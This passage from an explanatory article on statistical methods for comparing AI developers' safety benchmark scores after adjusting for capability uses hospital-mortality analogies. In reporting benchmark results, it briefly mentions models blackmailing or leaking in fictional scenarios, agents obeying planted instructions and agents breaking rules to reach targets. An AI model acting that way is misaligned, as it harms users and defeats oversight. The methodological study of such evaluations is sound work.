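where r_xy is the correlation between x and y, and so on. If both tests have a correlation of 0.8 with capability and 0.64 with each other, the partial correlation is zero, because capability explains all of their agreement. If they have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, it is 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44.

Wang and colleagues used a version based on ranks. They ranked the models on both measures and on capability, fitted each measure's ranks to the capability ranks, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of residuals. Using ranks makes the result less sensitive to extreme scores, but it discards the size of the differences, so this method can't show how many points safer one model is than another.

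The clearest result was a partial rank correlation of +0.72, across 19 models, between AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. Models that did fewer harmful tasks than their knowledge scores predicted also tended to resist jailbreaks better than predicted. In 99,999 random shuffles of the residuals, a correlation this strong was very rare (p = 0.0005). Resampling whole developers instead of single models gave a wide 95% interval, from +0.17 to +0.97.

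Some of the agreement may come from both tests using OpenAI models as graders. When Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by a Gemini model, the correlation was +0.67, so the shared grader probably isn't the main explanation. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result doesn't extend to other kinds of safety.

They also checked whether the safety scores still predicted success at customer-service tasks after adjusting for capability. None of the partial correlations was statistically significant, and the largest was 0.23 in size. But with 18 models, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least 0.62, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

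### Ceilings, curves and models outside the panel

When several models get the maximum score, adjusting for capability creates differences between them that the benchmark did not find. Wang and colleagues first measured jailbreak resistance with a single role-play prompt, and 11 of 22 models refused every request, so all 11 have the same raw score. If scores on such a benchmark rise with capability, the trend line predicts higher scores for the more capable models. Their residuals would then be lower, and the adjustment would rank the 11 models in reverse order of capability.

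When models reach the maximum score, the remedy is a harder test. Averaging over three jailbreak prompts left no model at the maximum and raised the partial correlation with AgentHarm from +0.50 to +0.72, which suggests that the ceiling had been hiding real differences between models.

A straight line also fits poorly near the ends of a scale, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. A common solution is to convert each score p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), before fitting the line. This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compared the two approaches on image models. On the CIFAR-10 image set, the line explained 98.1% of the variance with raw scores and 99.8% with logits.

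That improvement is small because the straight line already fitted very well. Safety scores scatter much more widely, so the choice of scale matters mainly for models near either end of the range. Logits can't fix a ceiling effect, because the logit of 100% is infinite.

Different groups of models may need different lines. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits one line for image models trained on ImageNet and another for those trained on YFCC-15M. A model's residual depends on which line the analyst uses. Developers also train their language models on different data, so a single line for the whole industry may be wrong for some models.

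The line is least reliable for models more capable than any in the panel. GPQA scores in the R-Judge example range from 28% to 77%, while Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond. Extending the line to that level gives an expected balanced accuracy of 0.88. The 95% interval around the line is ±0.04 at the panel's average GPQA score but ±0.14 at 91.9%, and the wider interval still assumes that the trend remains linear beyond the panel's range.

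A trend fitted to older models may not hold for newer ones, because the relation between capability and safety can change as developers release new models. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44 among the first 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. It was +0.54 among the next six models they added and +0.01 among the 13 after that. These groups are small and the differences may be due to chance, but an analyst who applied the original trend to the newer models could easily adjust their scores in the wrong direction. It is safest to refit the trend on a set of models that includes some at least as capable as those being compared.

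### When the capability measure is imperfect

Adjustment removes only the part of capability that the analyst has measured. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools over 120 summer days. Both rise in hot weather, and their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot they felt, which are a noisy measure of temperature, reduced it only to 0.33. An analyst who had only the ratings might have concluded that ice cream was linked to drowning for a reason other than heat.

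The size of the problem depends on the reliability of the capability measure, λ, which is the share of the variance in measured capability that comes from true capability. Suppose that safety scores rise by b points per unit of true capability, and that measured capability is true capability plus random error. The error spreads the models out along the capability axis without changing their safety scores, which reduces the slope of the fitted line from b to λb.

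Now suppose one developer's models are truly d units more capable than another's on average. Capability gives them an advantage of b × d points. If each developer has enough models for the errors to cancel out, the measured difference is also d, so the adjustment subtracts λ × b × d. What remains is

(1 − λ) × b × d

A share 1 − λ of the capability advantage therefore remains after the adjustment and looks like a difference in safety. In the example of Alder and Birch, capability gave Birch a 12-point advantage on the truthfulness test. With λ = 0.8, which is usually considered acceptable in psychology, 2.4 of those points remain. On the test of hazardous knowledge, 3 of the 15 points in Alder's favour remain. The adjusted scores would still rank Birch first on the truthfulness test and Alder first on the hazardous knowledge test, even though the two developers did equal safety work.

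*Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in studies of diet and health. It shows that if the suspected cause is measured perfectly, a more reliable measure of the confounder always leaves less bias. Westfall and Yarkoni's results seemed to show that a moderately reliable measure could be worse than a very poor one, but that happens only when the confounder and the suspected cause are assumed to be measured equally unreliably. In comparisons of developers, the suspected cause is the company that made the model, which is normally known with certainty, so improving the capability measure reduces the bias.

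Adding more models reduces random error but leaves the same share of the capability advantage in the adjusted score, where it becomes easier to mistake for a real difference in safety. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with a reliability of 0.8 and 30,000 observations, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time did so 25% of the time.

Reliability also depends on which models are in the panel. Suppose true capability has a variance of 0.8 and the error has a variance of 0.2, so that λ is 0.8. If the analyst keeps only frontier models, and the standard deviation of their true capability is half as large, the true variance falls to 0.2 and λ falls to 0.5. The adjustment would then remove only half of any capability advantage within that group. Comparing models within narrow capability bands has the same weakness. Two models with equal measured capability may differ in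 true capability, and the one from the generally stronger developer is more likely to be the more capable.

The knowledge tests that Wang and colleagues used are very reliable by the usual check. They compared results on two halves of each test's questions and estimated a reliability of 0.96 for MMLU and 0.97 for GPQA. But these estimates account only for error from the choice of questions. If a safety benchmark depends on skill with software tools, the relevant figure is roughly the squared correlation between the knowledge score and that skill. For example, the correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks would make λ only 0.36 and leave 64% of the advantage in place. That is probably too pessimistic, because the service test had only 40 tasks and ran once per model, and the resulting noise lowers the correlation.

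Analysts who know λ can divide the fitted slope by it before comparing developers' averages. With λ = 0.8, this restores the true slope and removes all 12 of Birch's points. If λ is really 0.9, dividing by 0.8 removes 13.5 points and makes Birch look 1.5 points worse than Alder. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error in the analysis and can show how reliable a measure would have to be for a conclusion to hold. A simpler approach is to repeat the comparison with several plausible values of λ and see whether the order of the developers changes.

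### Will people keep making the adjustment?

Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of controlling for capability would last once a safety metric became popular. They note that the norm is common in research on detecting inputs unlike a model's training data, where researchers often compare methods on the same underlying model. But they still prefer metrics that control for capability by design, such as the RMS calibration error, which leaves out the refinement term. A company can easily quote a raw score without the regression, but it can't remove a control that is built into the metric.

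This argument is weaker for independent analysts, who don't gain from a high score and can publish their adjusted figures every time. But their choice of panel, capability measure and formula can change the ranking. Fixing those choices before looking at the safety scores gives them less room to pick a result they like. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and rules before each stage of their audit, but they describe all their analyses as exploratory because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

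## Comparing developers after adjustment

Each adjusted score describes one model, so to compare developers, an analyst averages the adjusted scores of each developer's models and checks whether those averages differ by more than the scores of a single developer's models do. If they don't, knowing who developed a model does little to help predict how safe it is relative to its capability.

### How much of the variation lies between developers

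Wang and colleagues made this comparison in the last stage of their July 2026 audit, an exploratory preprint by independent researchers. The panel had grown to 41 models from 12 developers. They used the two safety tests described earlier, one on avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and one on resisting jailbreaks. For the first, they ran each model 25 times in each of four versions of the scenarios and used GPT-4o to classify the model's behavior. They dropped one model from the blackmail and leak results because its replies were cut short.

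The capability adjustment uses ranks, so a model's residual is roughly how many places higher or lower it ranks on safety than its MMLU and GPQA results predict. The adjusted comparison covers the seven developers with at least three models each, 33 models in all.

Their effect size, ε² (epsilon squared), starts from the share of the variation in the ranked residuals that lies between developers. Some of that share is due to chance, because the averages of small groups always differ a little. With k developers and n models, chance alone produces an average share of (k − 1)/(n − 1), and the usual correction is

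ε² = (share − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose three developers have three models each, ranked from 1 to 9, with 9 the safest for its capability. Alder's models rank 9, 8 and 5, Birch's 7, 4 and 3, and Cedar's 6, 2 and 1. Differences between developers account for 48% of the variance in ranks, compared with 25% expected by chance, so ε² is 0.30. Alder is clearly ahead on average, but its weakest model ranks below the best model of each rival.

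In the audit, ε² was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, the first value ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 and the second from 0.41 to 0.69, so no single company accounts for the whole effect. Anthropic contributes most to the blackmail and leak result. Its models score near the maximum, and leaving them out gives the lowest value, 0.27.

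The difference between 0.34 and 0.57 may partly come from measurement, because a noisier outcome hides more of the differences between developers. A model's record on blackmail agreed only moderately with its record on leaks, which gives an estimated reliability of 0.70, compared with 0.97 for the jailbreak test.

Models of similar capability can still have very different safety scores. For example, o3-mini scored 0.99 on avoiding blackmail and leaks, while DeepSeek V3 scored 0.19. Among all models with a capability score above 0.4, scores ranged from 0.01 to 1.00 on that outcome and from 0.45 to 0.99 on jailbreaks.

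Wang and colleagues give no p-value for the developer effect. The usual test would shuffle the developers' names among the models, which assumes that any model could equally well have come from any company. The researchers present ε² as a description of the models they tested, and it doesn't show how other models from the same companies would behave.

### Differences inside one developer

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters and similar published GPQA scores, 46.7% and 50.0%. But their AgentHarm safety scores in the audit are 0.78 and 0.39, which puts them third and fourteenth out of 18 models. The trend line for AgentHarm predicts a difference of less than 0.01. An outsider who tested only one of the two would rank Meta among the safest developers if it was Llama 3.1 and near the bottom if it was Llama 3.3.

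Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, found the same problem with small models. He gave 18 models from six developers short passages with a gap to fill, and used their word choices to measure traits such as sycophancy and overconfidence. Another trait was false balance, or treating a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as equals. On a scale from 1 to 5, where lower is better, Anthropic's three models scored between 1.40 and 1.45. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did better, at 1.34, but Meta still had the worst average because its Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.23. Without that model, Meta would have moved from fifth place to third.

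Bosnjakovic kept the small Llama in the comparison because customers use such models for cheap, routine work. Including it makes sense for a company choosing a supplier. But he didn't match the developers' models on capability, so his averages partly reflect which sizes of model each developer offers.

Averages also mix old models with new ones. Bosnjakovic compared successive generations at four developers, and the newer model did better in 26 of 30 comparisons. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tests AI agents in automatically generated scenarios, attacks succeeded much less often against Gemini 3 Flash Preview than against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaging the two results would misrepresent both Google's past practice and its current practice.

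*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and harmful compliance varied less within the Llama and Qwen families than between them, even across generations. The differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.14), because each family had only a few generations to compare.

### The slope within each developer

Wang and colleagues also calculated a within-developer slope for each of the six developers with at least four models. The slope is a rank correlation, and a positive value means that the developer's more capable models tended to be safer.

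| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | 30 | −0.14 | +0.26 |

These results are weak evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI make their best models safer while Mistral does the opposite. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect correlation, positive or negative, occurs by chance one time in 12. With three developers of four models each, the chance that at least one has a perfect correlation on a given outcome is 23%. Qwen's slope also changes from −0.90 to +0.80 between the two outcomes, so it can't reflect a general habit of the company.

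Within-developer slopes can still correct a fault in the usual adjustment. Suppose Birch now does more safety work than Alder. Alder's three models have capability scores of 1, 2 and 3 and safety scores of 60, 62 and 64. Birch's have capability scores of 3, 4 and 5 and safety scores of 74, 76 and 78. At a capability of 3, Birch is 10 points safer. But a single line through all six models has a slope of 5 points per unit, compared with 2 within each developer, because it attributes part of the effect of Birch's extra safety work to capability. The average residuals are −2 for Alder and +2 for Birch, so the adjusted difference is only 4 points.

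The remedy is to estimate capability and developer effects together:

safety score = constant + slope × capability + developer effect + error

The slope now comes only from comparing models from the same developer. In the example, the slope is 2, and the developer effects differ by the full 10 points. Statisticians call this method a fixed-effects regression.

In the audit, fitting a single line to all developers probably does little harm on average. Across the whole panel, capability had a correlation of −0.16 with avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.34 with resisting jailbreaks, close to the average within-developer slopes of −0.14 and +0.26. The line may still be wrong for individual developers. If their slopes really differ as much as they appear to, the difference between two developers depends on how capable their models are, and no single number can describe it.

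Fixed effects have drawbacks too. They require several models from each developer, spread over a range of capability. They also make errors in the capability score matter more, because one developer's models usually differ less in capability than models across the industry do.

### Developer effects with compute, size or skill held fixed

The largest study of this kind is about capability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether some companies get better results from the same training compute. They used 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025 and fitted

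ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + slope × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + error

where y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The developer accounted for 14% to 34% of the differences in performance, depending on which models they included. But after they allowed for compute, developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile still used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. Even with hundreds of models, there was at least as much variation between individual models as between companies.

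To study safety the same way, an analyst would use a safety score as the outcome and replace compute with a capability score. Nakao and Takemoto (2026) came close to this in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. On average, Claude models violated medical ethics in 13.5% of cases, Gemini models in 28.0%, GPT models in 36.9% and Llama models in 80.7%. If their test of family differences included all 72 models, the result implies an ε² of about 0.58 before any adjustment.

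When model size and release date were held fixed for 45 open-weight models from four families, the estimated variation between families fell to zero. This is the best evidence that apparent differences between developers can come from the size and age of their models.

The adjusted analysis is not conclusive, though. It excludes Claude, GPT and Gemini models because their developers don't publish their sizes, so the largest gaps in the raw results remain unexplained. It also covers only four families, which Nakao and Takemoto acknowledge is too few to estimate the variation between families reliably. And if one developer's models are newer on average, and safer because the developer did more safety work, adjusting for release date could remove part of the difference an analyst wants to find.

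Another approach is to measure skill on the same kind of task the safety benchmark uses, which avoids much of the problem with general knowledge tests. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test for coding agents, includes "capability twins", matched tasks that check whether an agent can do the work at all. Models with similar results on the twins differed markedly in how often attacks on them succeeded.

An agent's safety can also depend on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Attacks on Qwen3.8-Max succeeded much less often in the Pi harness than in OpenCode, although its results on the twins were comparable. If each developer's model runs in a different harness, a difference between harnesses can look like a difference between developers.

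### Why 33 models are fewer than they seem

Models from one developer often share training data, methods and staff, and some are smaller or later versions of others. Each extra model from the same company therefore adds less information than a model from a new one. A standard formula gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

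Here m is the average number of models per developer and r is the correlation between models of the same developer. The audit's group comparison had 33 models, or about 4.7 per developer. If r is about 0.57, close to the ε² for jailbreaks, those 33 models provide roughly as much information about an industry-wide average as 11 independent models would.

For claims about the industry, such as a correlation between two benchmarks, analysts should resample whole developers. They draw developers at random with replacement, include all the models from each one drawn, recalculate the result and repeat. Wang and colleagues used this method to check whether AgentHarm predicts jailbreak resistance better than it predicts avoidance of blackmail and leaks. The interval for the difference between the two correlations was +0.07 to +1.10 when they resampled single models and 0.00 to +1.10 when they resampled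 developers, so only the first interval excludes zero.

The way errors are grouped can determine whether a result is statistically significant. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examined whether Chinese models are especially likely to refuse requests about collective action when the topic is political, and found an extra refusal rate of 18.8 percentage points. The p-value was 0.037 with errors grouped by the 18 topics, and 0.26 with errors grouped by the only four models. Grouping by topic treats those four models as given, while grouping by model allows for the possibility that other models would behave differently.

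*RefusalBench* (2026), which tests refusals of biological research prompts, estimates the effect of being an Anthropic model with standard errors clustered by prompt. That is a fair way to test whether the result would hold with other prompts, but not whether it would hold with other Anthropic models.

When comparing two named developers, the number of models from each limits how low the p-value can go. Six models, three from each developer, can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every model from one developer is safer than every model from the other, the two-sided p-value from a permutation test is 2/20, or 0.10. With four models each, the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Adding test questions can't lower these limits, because it only makes each model's score more precise.

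Using too few questions is also a problem. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) gave each model only ten safety evaluations. The best and worst average scores were 34 points apart, but no model differed significantly from the others after a correction for multiple comparisons.

In the audit, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm disappeared when the panel grew from seven models to 18. The correlation still depends on which developers are included. It is +0.02 with all of them and ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer is left out at a time.

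### Another benchmark, another ranking

A developer that does well on one safety benchmark after adjustment may do badly on another. The figures below are new calculations from the audit's main table. They show the average residual for each of the three developers with at least three models in the table, using a line fitted to published GPQA scores across all 18 models.

| Developer | Models | AgentHarm (refusing or failing harmful tasks) | InjecAgent (resisting planted instructions) | R-Judge (recognising unsafe records) |
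|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3 | +0.14 | −0.34 | −0.10 |
| OpenAI | 6 | −0.07 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 3 | −0.25 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

Each developer comes first on one benchmark. Some of the gaps between developers are small, and Meta's lead on AgentHarm depends heavily on which of its models are included. But Meta's poor result on InjecAgent is consistent across its three models, which resisted only 31% to 35% of the attacks to which they gave valid replies.

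Agreement between the benchmarks is weak for individual models too. In Wang and colleagues' data, the rank correlation was +0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Each benchmark tests a different behaviour, so weak agreement doesn't mean any of them is faulty.

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested 12 newer models on four benchmarks. AgentDojo, like InjecAgent, plants an attacker's instructions in the material an agent reads, and ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to reach a target. The table gives unsafe results for seven of the models, so lower numbers are safer.

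| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average. The benchmarks' rankings of the models gave 0.10 (p = 0.94), so there was no evidence that the benchmarks agree.

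The AgentDojo results need checking before anyone relies on that figure. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently obeyed the planted instructions every time on AgentDojo but never on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues say that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, but this doesn't explain why the same agents ignored them on InjecAgent. They calculate attack success as one minus AgentDojo's security score, so if they misread the direction of that score, the whole column would be reversed. This is only a suspicion, but correcting such an error would raise W from about 0.19 to 0.56, recalculated from the published table with a correction for ties.

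Ten of the 11 models with complete results scored zero on InjecAgent, so it barely affects the ranking. The audit's evidence of disagreement is therefore more reliable, although it covers older models.

Other studies find much more consistent rankings within a single test. Bosnjakovic ranked five developers on 14 undesirable behaviours and found a W of 0.53, compared with an average of 0.07 for 14 random rankings. Anthropic came first or second on 13 of them. But the study tested all 14 behaviours with the same kind of gap-filling question. Several were also forms of sycophancy, and false balance appeared twice, with the scale reversed the second time, so the 14 rankings provide less evidence than 14 unrelated tests would.

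*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) ranked five models by safety on several kinds of harmful request and found a similar order across them, with an average rank correlation of 0.68. But it tested only one model from each developer. The safest was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the least safe was a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, so the ranking can't separate the developer's effect from that of model size. Llama ranked first here, but the Llama family had the highest violation rate in the hospital robot test.

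The choice of benchmark matters even when the developer and the underlying model are the same. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model was much less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent. An analyst comparing developers should therefore report the difference on each benchmark separately, because an average would depend mostly on which benchmarks it included.

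## What a remaining difference says about safety effort

Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety between developers, but they don't claim that the developer caused the difference. Their capability score may miss skill at agent tasks, each company contributed few models, and some companies' models covered only a narrow range of capability. Treating the difference as a sign of safety effort requires further assumptions. If those fail, a developer that does a lot of safety work can have an adjusted score of zero, and one that does little can rank near the top.

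### When effort rises with capability

Regression on capability gives a fair picture of effort only if the two are unrelated. Suppose instead that richer developers train stronger models and also do more safety work:

score = 0.5 × capability + effort

effort = 0.5 × capability

Substituting the second line into the first gives score = capability. Three invented developers would look like this:

| Developer | Capability | Points from effort | Safety score | Expected score | Adjusted score |
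|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Birch | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Cedar | 80 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Cedar's safety work adds twice as many points as Alder's. But the trend line has a slope of 1 and passes through all three developers' scores, so every residual is zero. Half of that slope comes from effort, but the regression attributes all of it to capability. This is over-adjustment, a correction that removes part of the effect the analyst wanted to measure.

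More generally, suppose capability itself adds b points to the score per unit, and safety effort adds a points per unit of capability plus an amount u that is particular to each developer. With enough developers, the fitted slope is a + b and the adjusted score is u. The adjusted score measures how unusual a developer's effort is for its capability, not how large the effort is. If effort and capability have a correlation of 0.8, only 36% (1 − 0.8²) of the variance in effort remains after the adjustment.

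So equal adjusted scores don't imply equal effort. They could also arise if the most capable developers did the least safety work. If effort were −0.3 × capability, the score would be 0.2 × capability, and every residual would again be zero.

Estimating the slope within each developer solves the problem only if each developer puts the same safety effort into all its models. If Cedar does more safety work on its more capable models, the slope among Cedar's own models is also too steep.

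Reporting the raw difference alongside the adjusted one is a partial remedy. Cedar leads Alder by 40 points before adjustment and by 0 after it, while the true difference in effort is 20. The true difference lies between the raw and adjusted ones when capability and effort both raise the score and effort rises with capability.

That range doesn't help on a benchmark where capability lowers the score. If the score is 80 − 0.5 × capability + effort, all three developers score 80. The raw and adjusted differences are both zero, even though Cedar's effort adds 20 points more than Alder's. When a safety score hardly changes with capability, growing effort may therefore have offset a growing danger.

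A similar problem arose with Hospital Compare, a US government website that reported hospital death rates. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015) examined the model behind it. Hospitals that treated few patients had higher death rates on average, and the model attributed this to riskier patients instead of to the hospitals. Its adjustment then removed practically all the differences in mortality between these small hospitals. Other research has generally found higher mortality at such hospitals even after adjustment for patients' risk, so the model may have hidden a real difference in care.

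### Safety training that changes capability

Safety work can also change a model's capability. Researchers call a loss of capability the safety tax, or alignment tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid this loss, defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance compared with the same model before safety training.

The evidence is mixed on how much general ability a model loses through safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and the dataset that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. In an earlier study that the survey covers, training on human feedback worsened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The survey defines this loss as inevitable.

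*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), however, finds that LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone, can make reasoning models safer without harming their reasoning. Other researchers freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning, or train on shorter chains of reasoning, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The safety tax seems to depend so much on the method that one correction for the whole industry would be wrong for many models.

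The tax's effect on an adjusted score depends on the slope. Suppose safety training directly adds 8 points to a safety score, and the score also rises by 0.5 points per unit of capability.

| Effect of the training on capability | Change in raw score | Change in expected score | Change in adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 6 | +5 | −3 | +8 |
| No change | +8 | 0 | +8 |
| Rises by 6 | +11 | +3 | +8 |

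The adjusted score gives the developer 8 points in every row, while the model's users get an improvement of 5, 8 or 11. As a measure of effort, 8 is right if the change in capability was a side effect, but too low if the change was part of the safety work. For example, a developer might train its model to follow long instructions more carefully so that it notices a prohibition on page nine. That would probably raise the model's capability score too, and the adjustment would subtract some of the benefit.

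Epidemiologists call this overadjustment bias, which *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) defines as controlling for a variable on the causal path from cause to outcome. A study of salt and strokes that compared only people with equal blood pressure would miss any strokes that salt causes by raising blood pressure.

The effect would be moderate on the benchmarks examined earlier. A tax of ten points on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, would lower a model's expected balanced accuracy on R-Judge by about 0.04, half the typical scatter around the line. It would change the expected AgentHarm score by only about 0.02.

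Capability training can also affect safety. *Mitigating Safety Tax* summarises research in which training on worked reasoning severely damaged a model's safety. On many benchmarks, such training would raise a model's expected score and lower its actual score, so its adjusted score would fall even if the developer's safety work hadn't changed.

### What happened when hospitals were compared this way

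Health researchers have long experience with the same kind of inference. A hospital's standardised mortality ratio is the number of deaths divided by the number expected from its patients' age, diagnosis and other risk factors, times 100. A ratio of 120 means 20% more deaths than expected. Patients' risk here corresponds to capability in AI models. Dr Foster Intelligence, a company that published these ratios, presented them in its 2007 guide to English hospitals as an effective way to compare safety and quality.

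*Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* uses the term "case-mix adjustment fallacy" for attributing all the unexplained variation to quality of care. It also warns of the "constant risk fallacy", the assumption that a risk factor has the same relation to death in every hospital. Jon Nicholl, a health services researcher, had identified the latter fallacy earlier.

*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) shows how far this can mislead. In its hypothetical example, two identical hospitals each have 7,000 patients and 1,500 deaths. Hospital A correctly records its patients' other illnesses, while hospital B omits many. B's patients therefore look healthier than they are, and the formula gives 743 expected deaths there, compared with 1,500 at A. The ratios are 100 for A and 202 for B. A simple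 count of deaths would have correctly shown that the hospitals were equal.

The formula can also be wrong when the records are accurate. Some hospitals admit many people with minor complaints as emergencies. Because the formula treats emergency patients as seriously ill, these hospitals get credit for saving people who were never in much danger.

Mohammed and colleagues then looked for the problem in data from four English hospitals with ratios between 88 and 143. For each risk factor, they tested whether its relation to death differed from the one in the national formula. They found no clear difference for patients' sex or the deprivation of their home area. But emergency admission raised the odds of death by 38% to 355% more than the formula allowed, depending on the hospital and year. The hospital with the lowest ratio also recorded the largest number of other serious illnesses per patient.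 As all four hospitals began to record more diagnoses, the discrepancies for other illnesses shrank, which suggests that recording habits had caused part of them.

A hospital with a high ratio could still be giving bad care. Mid Staffordshire, one of the four hospitals, had a ratio of 127, and a public inquiry later found serious failures there.

Mohammed and colleagues suggest checking a suspect risk factor by asking whether its recorded value would change if the same patient went to another hospital. The patient's age wouldn't change, but the list of recorded illnesses might. The equivalent question for AI is whether a model's capability score would change if another company had run the tests. Published scores often would, because developers choose their own prompts and reasoning settings.

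Suppose two identical models both score 75 on safety, and the expected safety score is 40 + 0.5 × capability. Birch tests its model at full reasoning effort and reports a capability of 70, while Alder uses a lower setting and reports 60. The expected score is then 75 for Birch's model and 70 for Alder's, so their adjusted scores are 0 and +5. The adjustment creates a 5-point difference between identical models. Testing all models under the same protocol prevents this, although a knowledge test may still reflect the abilities of one company's agents better than another's.

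A single slope also fails when capability affects safety differently at different companies. If Alder's scores follow 60 + 4 × capability and Birch's are always 70, Birch is 6 points safer at a capability of 1 and Alder is 6 points safer at a capability of 4. These differences average to zero, which is wrong at both capability levels. Mohammed and colleagues checked for this problem by adding a term for each combination of hospital and risk factor, and the same check works for developers and capability. But the slopes in the audit come from only four to eight models per developer, so the check would detect only very large differences in slope.

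### How much of the remainder could be effort?

Even after a perfect adjustment, the remaining difference reflects everything else that affects the outcome. *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality* (2012) estimated how much of the variation in hospitals' adjusted mortality ratios could come from deaths that better care would have prevented.

If 6% of hospital deaths are preventable, and the preventable death rate has a standard deviation of 40% of its own average, then preventable deaths give hospitals' total death rates a standard deviation of 0.06 × 40% = 2.4% of the average death rate. Total death rates have a standard deviation of 20% of that average. Adjustment explains 80% of their variance, which leaves a standard deviation of 20% × √0.2 = 8.9%. Preventable deaths can then account for at most (2.4/8.9)², or about 7%, of the variance in adjusted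 mortality. Under a slightly different assumption, the limit is 8%.

An extreme ratio is therefore a poor warning sign. Of the hospitals with the highest 2.5% of ratios, at most 9% would be among the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths. If 15% of deaths were preventable, that share could rise to 30%.

Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, tested whether hospitals with higher mortality ratios have more avoidable deaths. Experienced doctors read the records of 100 randomly chosen deaths at each of 34 English hospital trusts, and judged that 3.6% of the deaths were probably avoidable. Where the ratio was 10 points higher, the share of deaths judged avoidable was only 0.3 percentage points higher (95% interval −0.2 to 0.7). Hogan and colleagues concluded that the ratios are not a useful guide to avoidable deaths.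 But the interval includes 0.5, the smallest value they had called clinically important, so their data don't rule out a relation that matters. Their measure of avoidable deaths was also rough, because pairs of doctors who read the same record agreed only moderately.

AI developers may be easier to compare than hospitals, because most people who die in hospital would have died under any care, while a developer's training can largely determine whether its model refuses a harmful request. According to the modelling study, adjusted rates should work better for outcomes that good care can usually prevent, such as pressure ulcers. By the same reasoning, a gap in jailbreak resistance is better evidence of effort than an equal gap in truthfulness, which depends heavily on knowledge.

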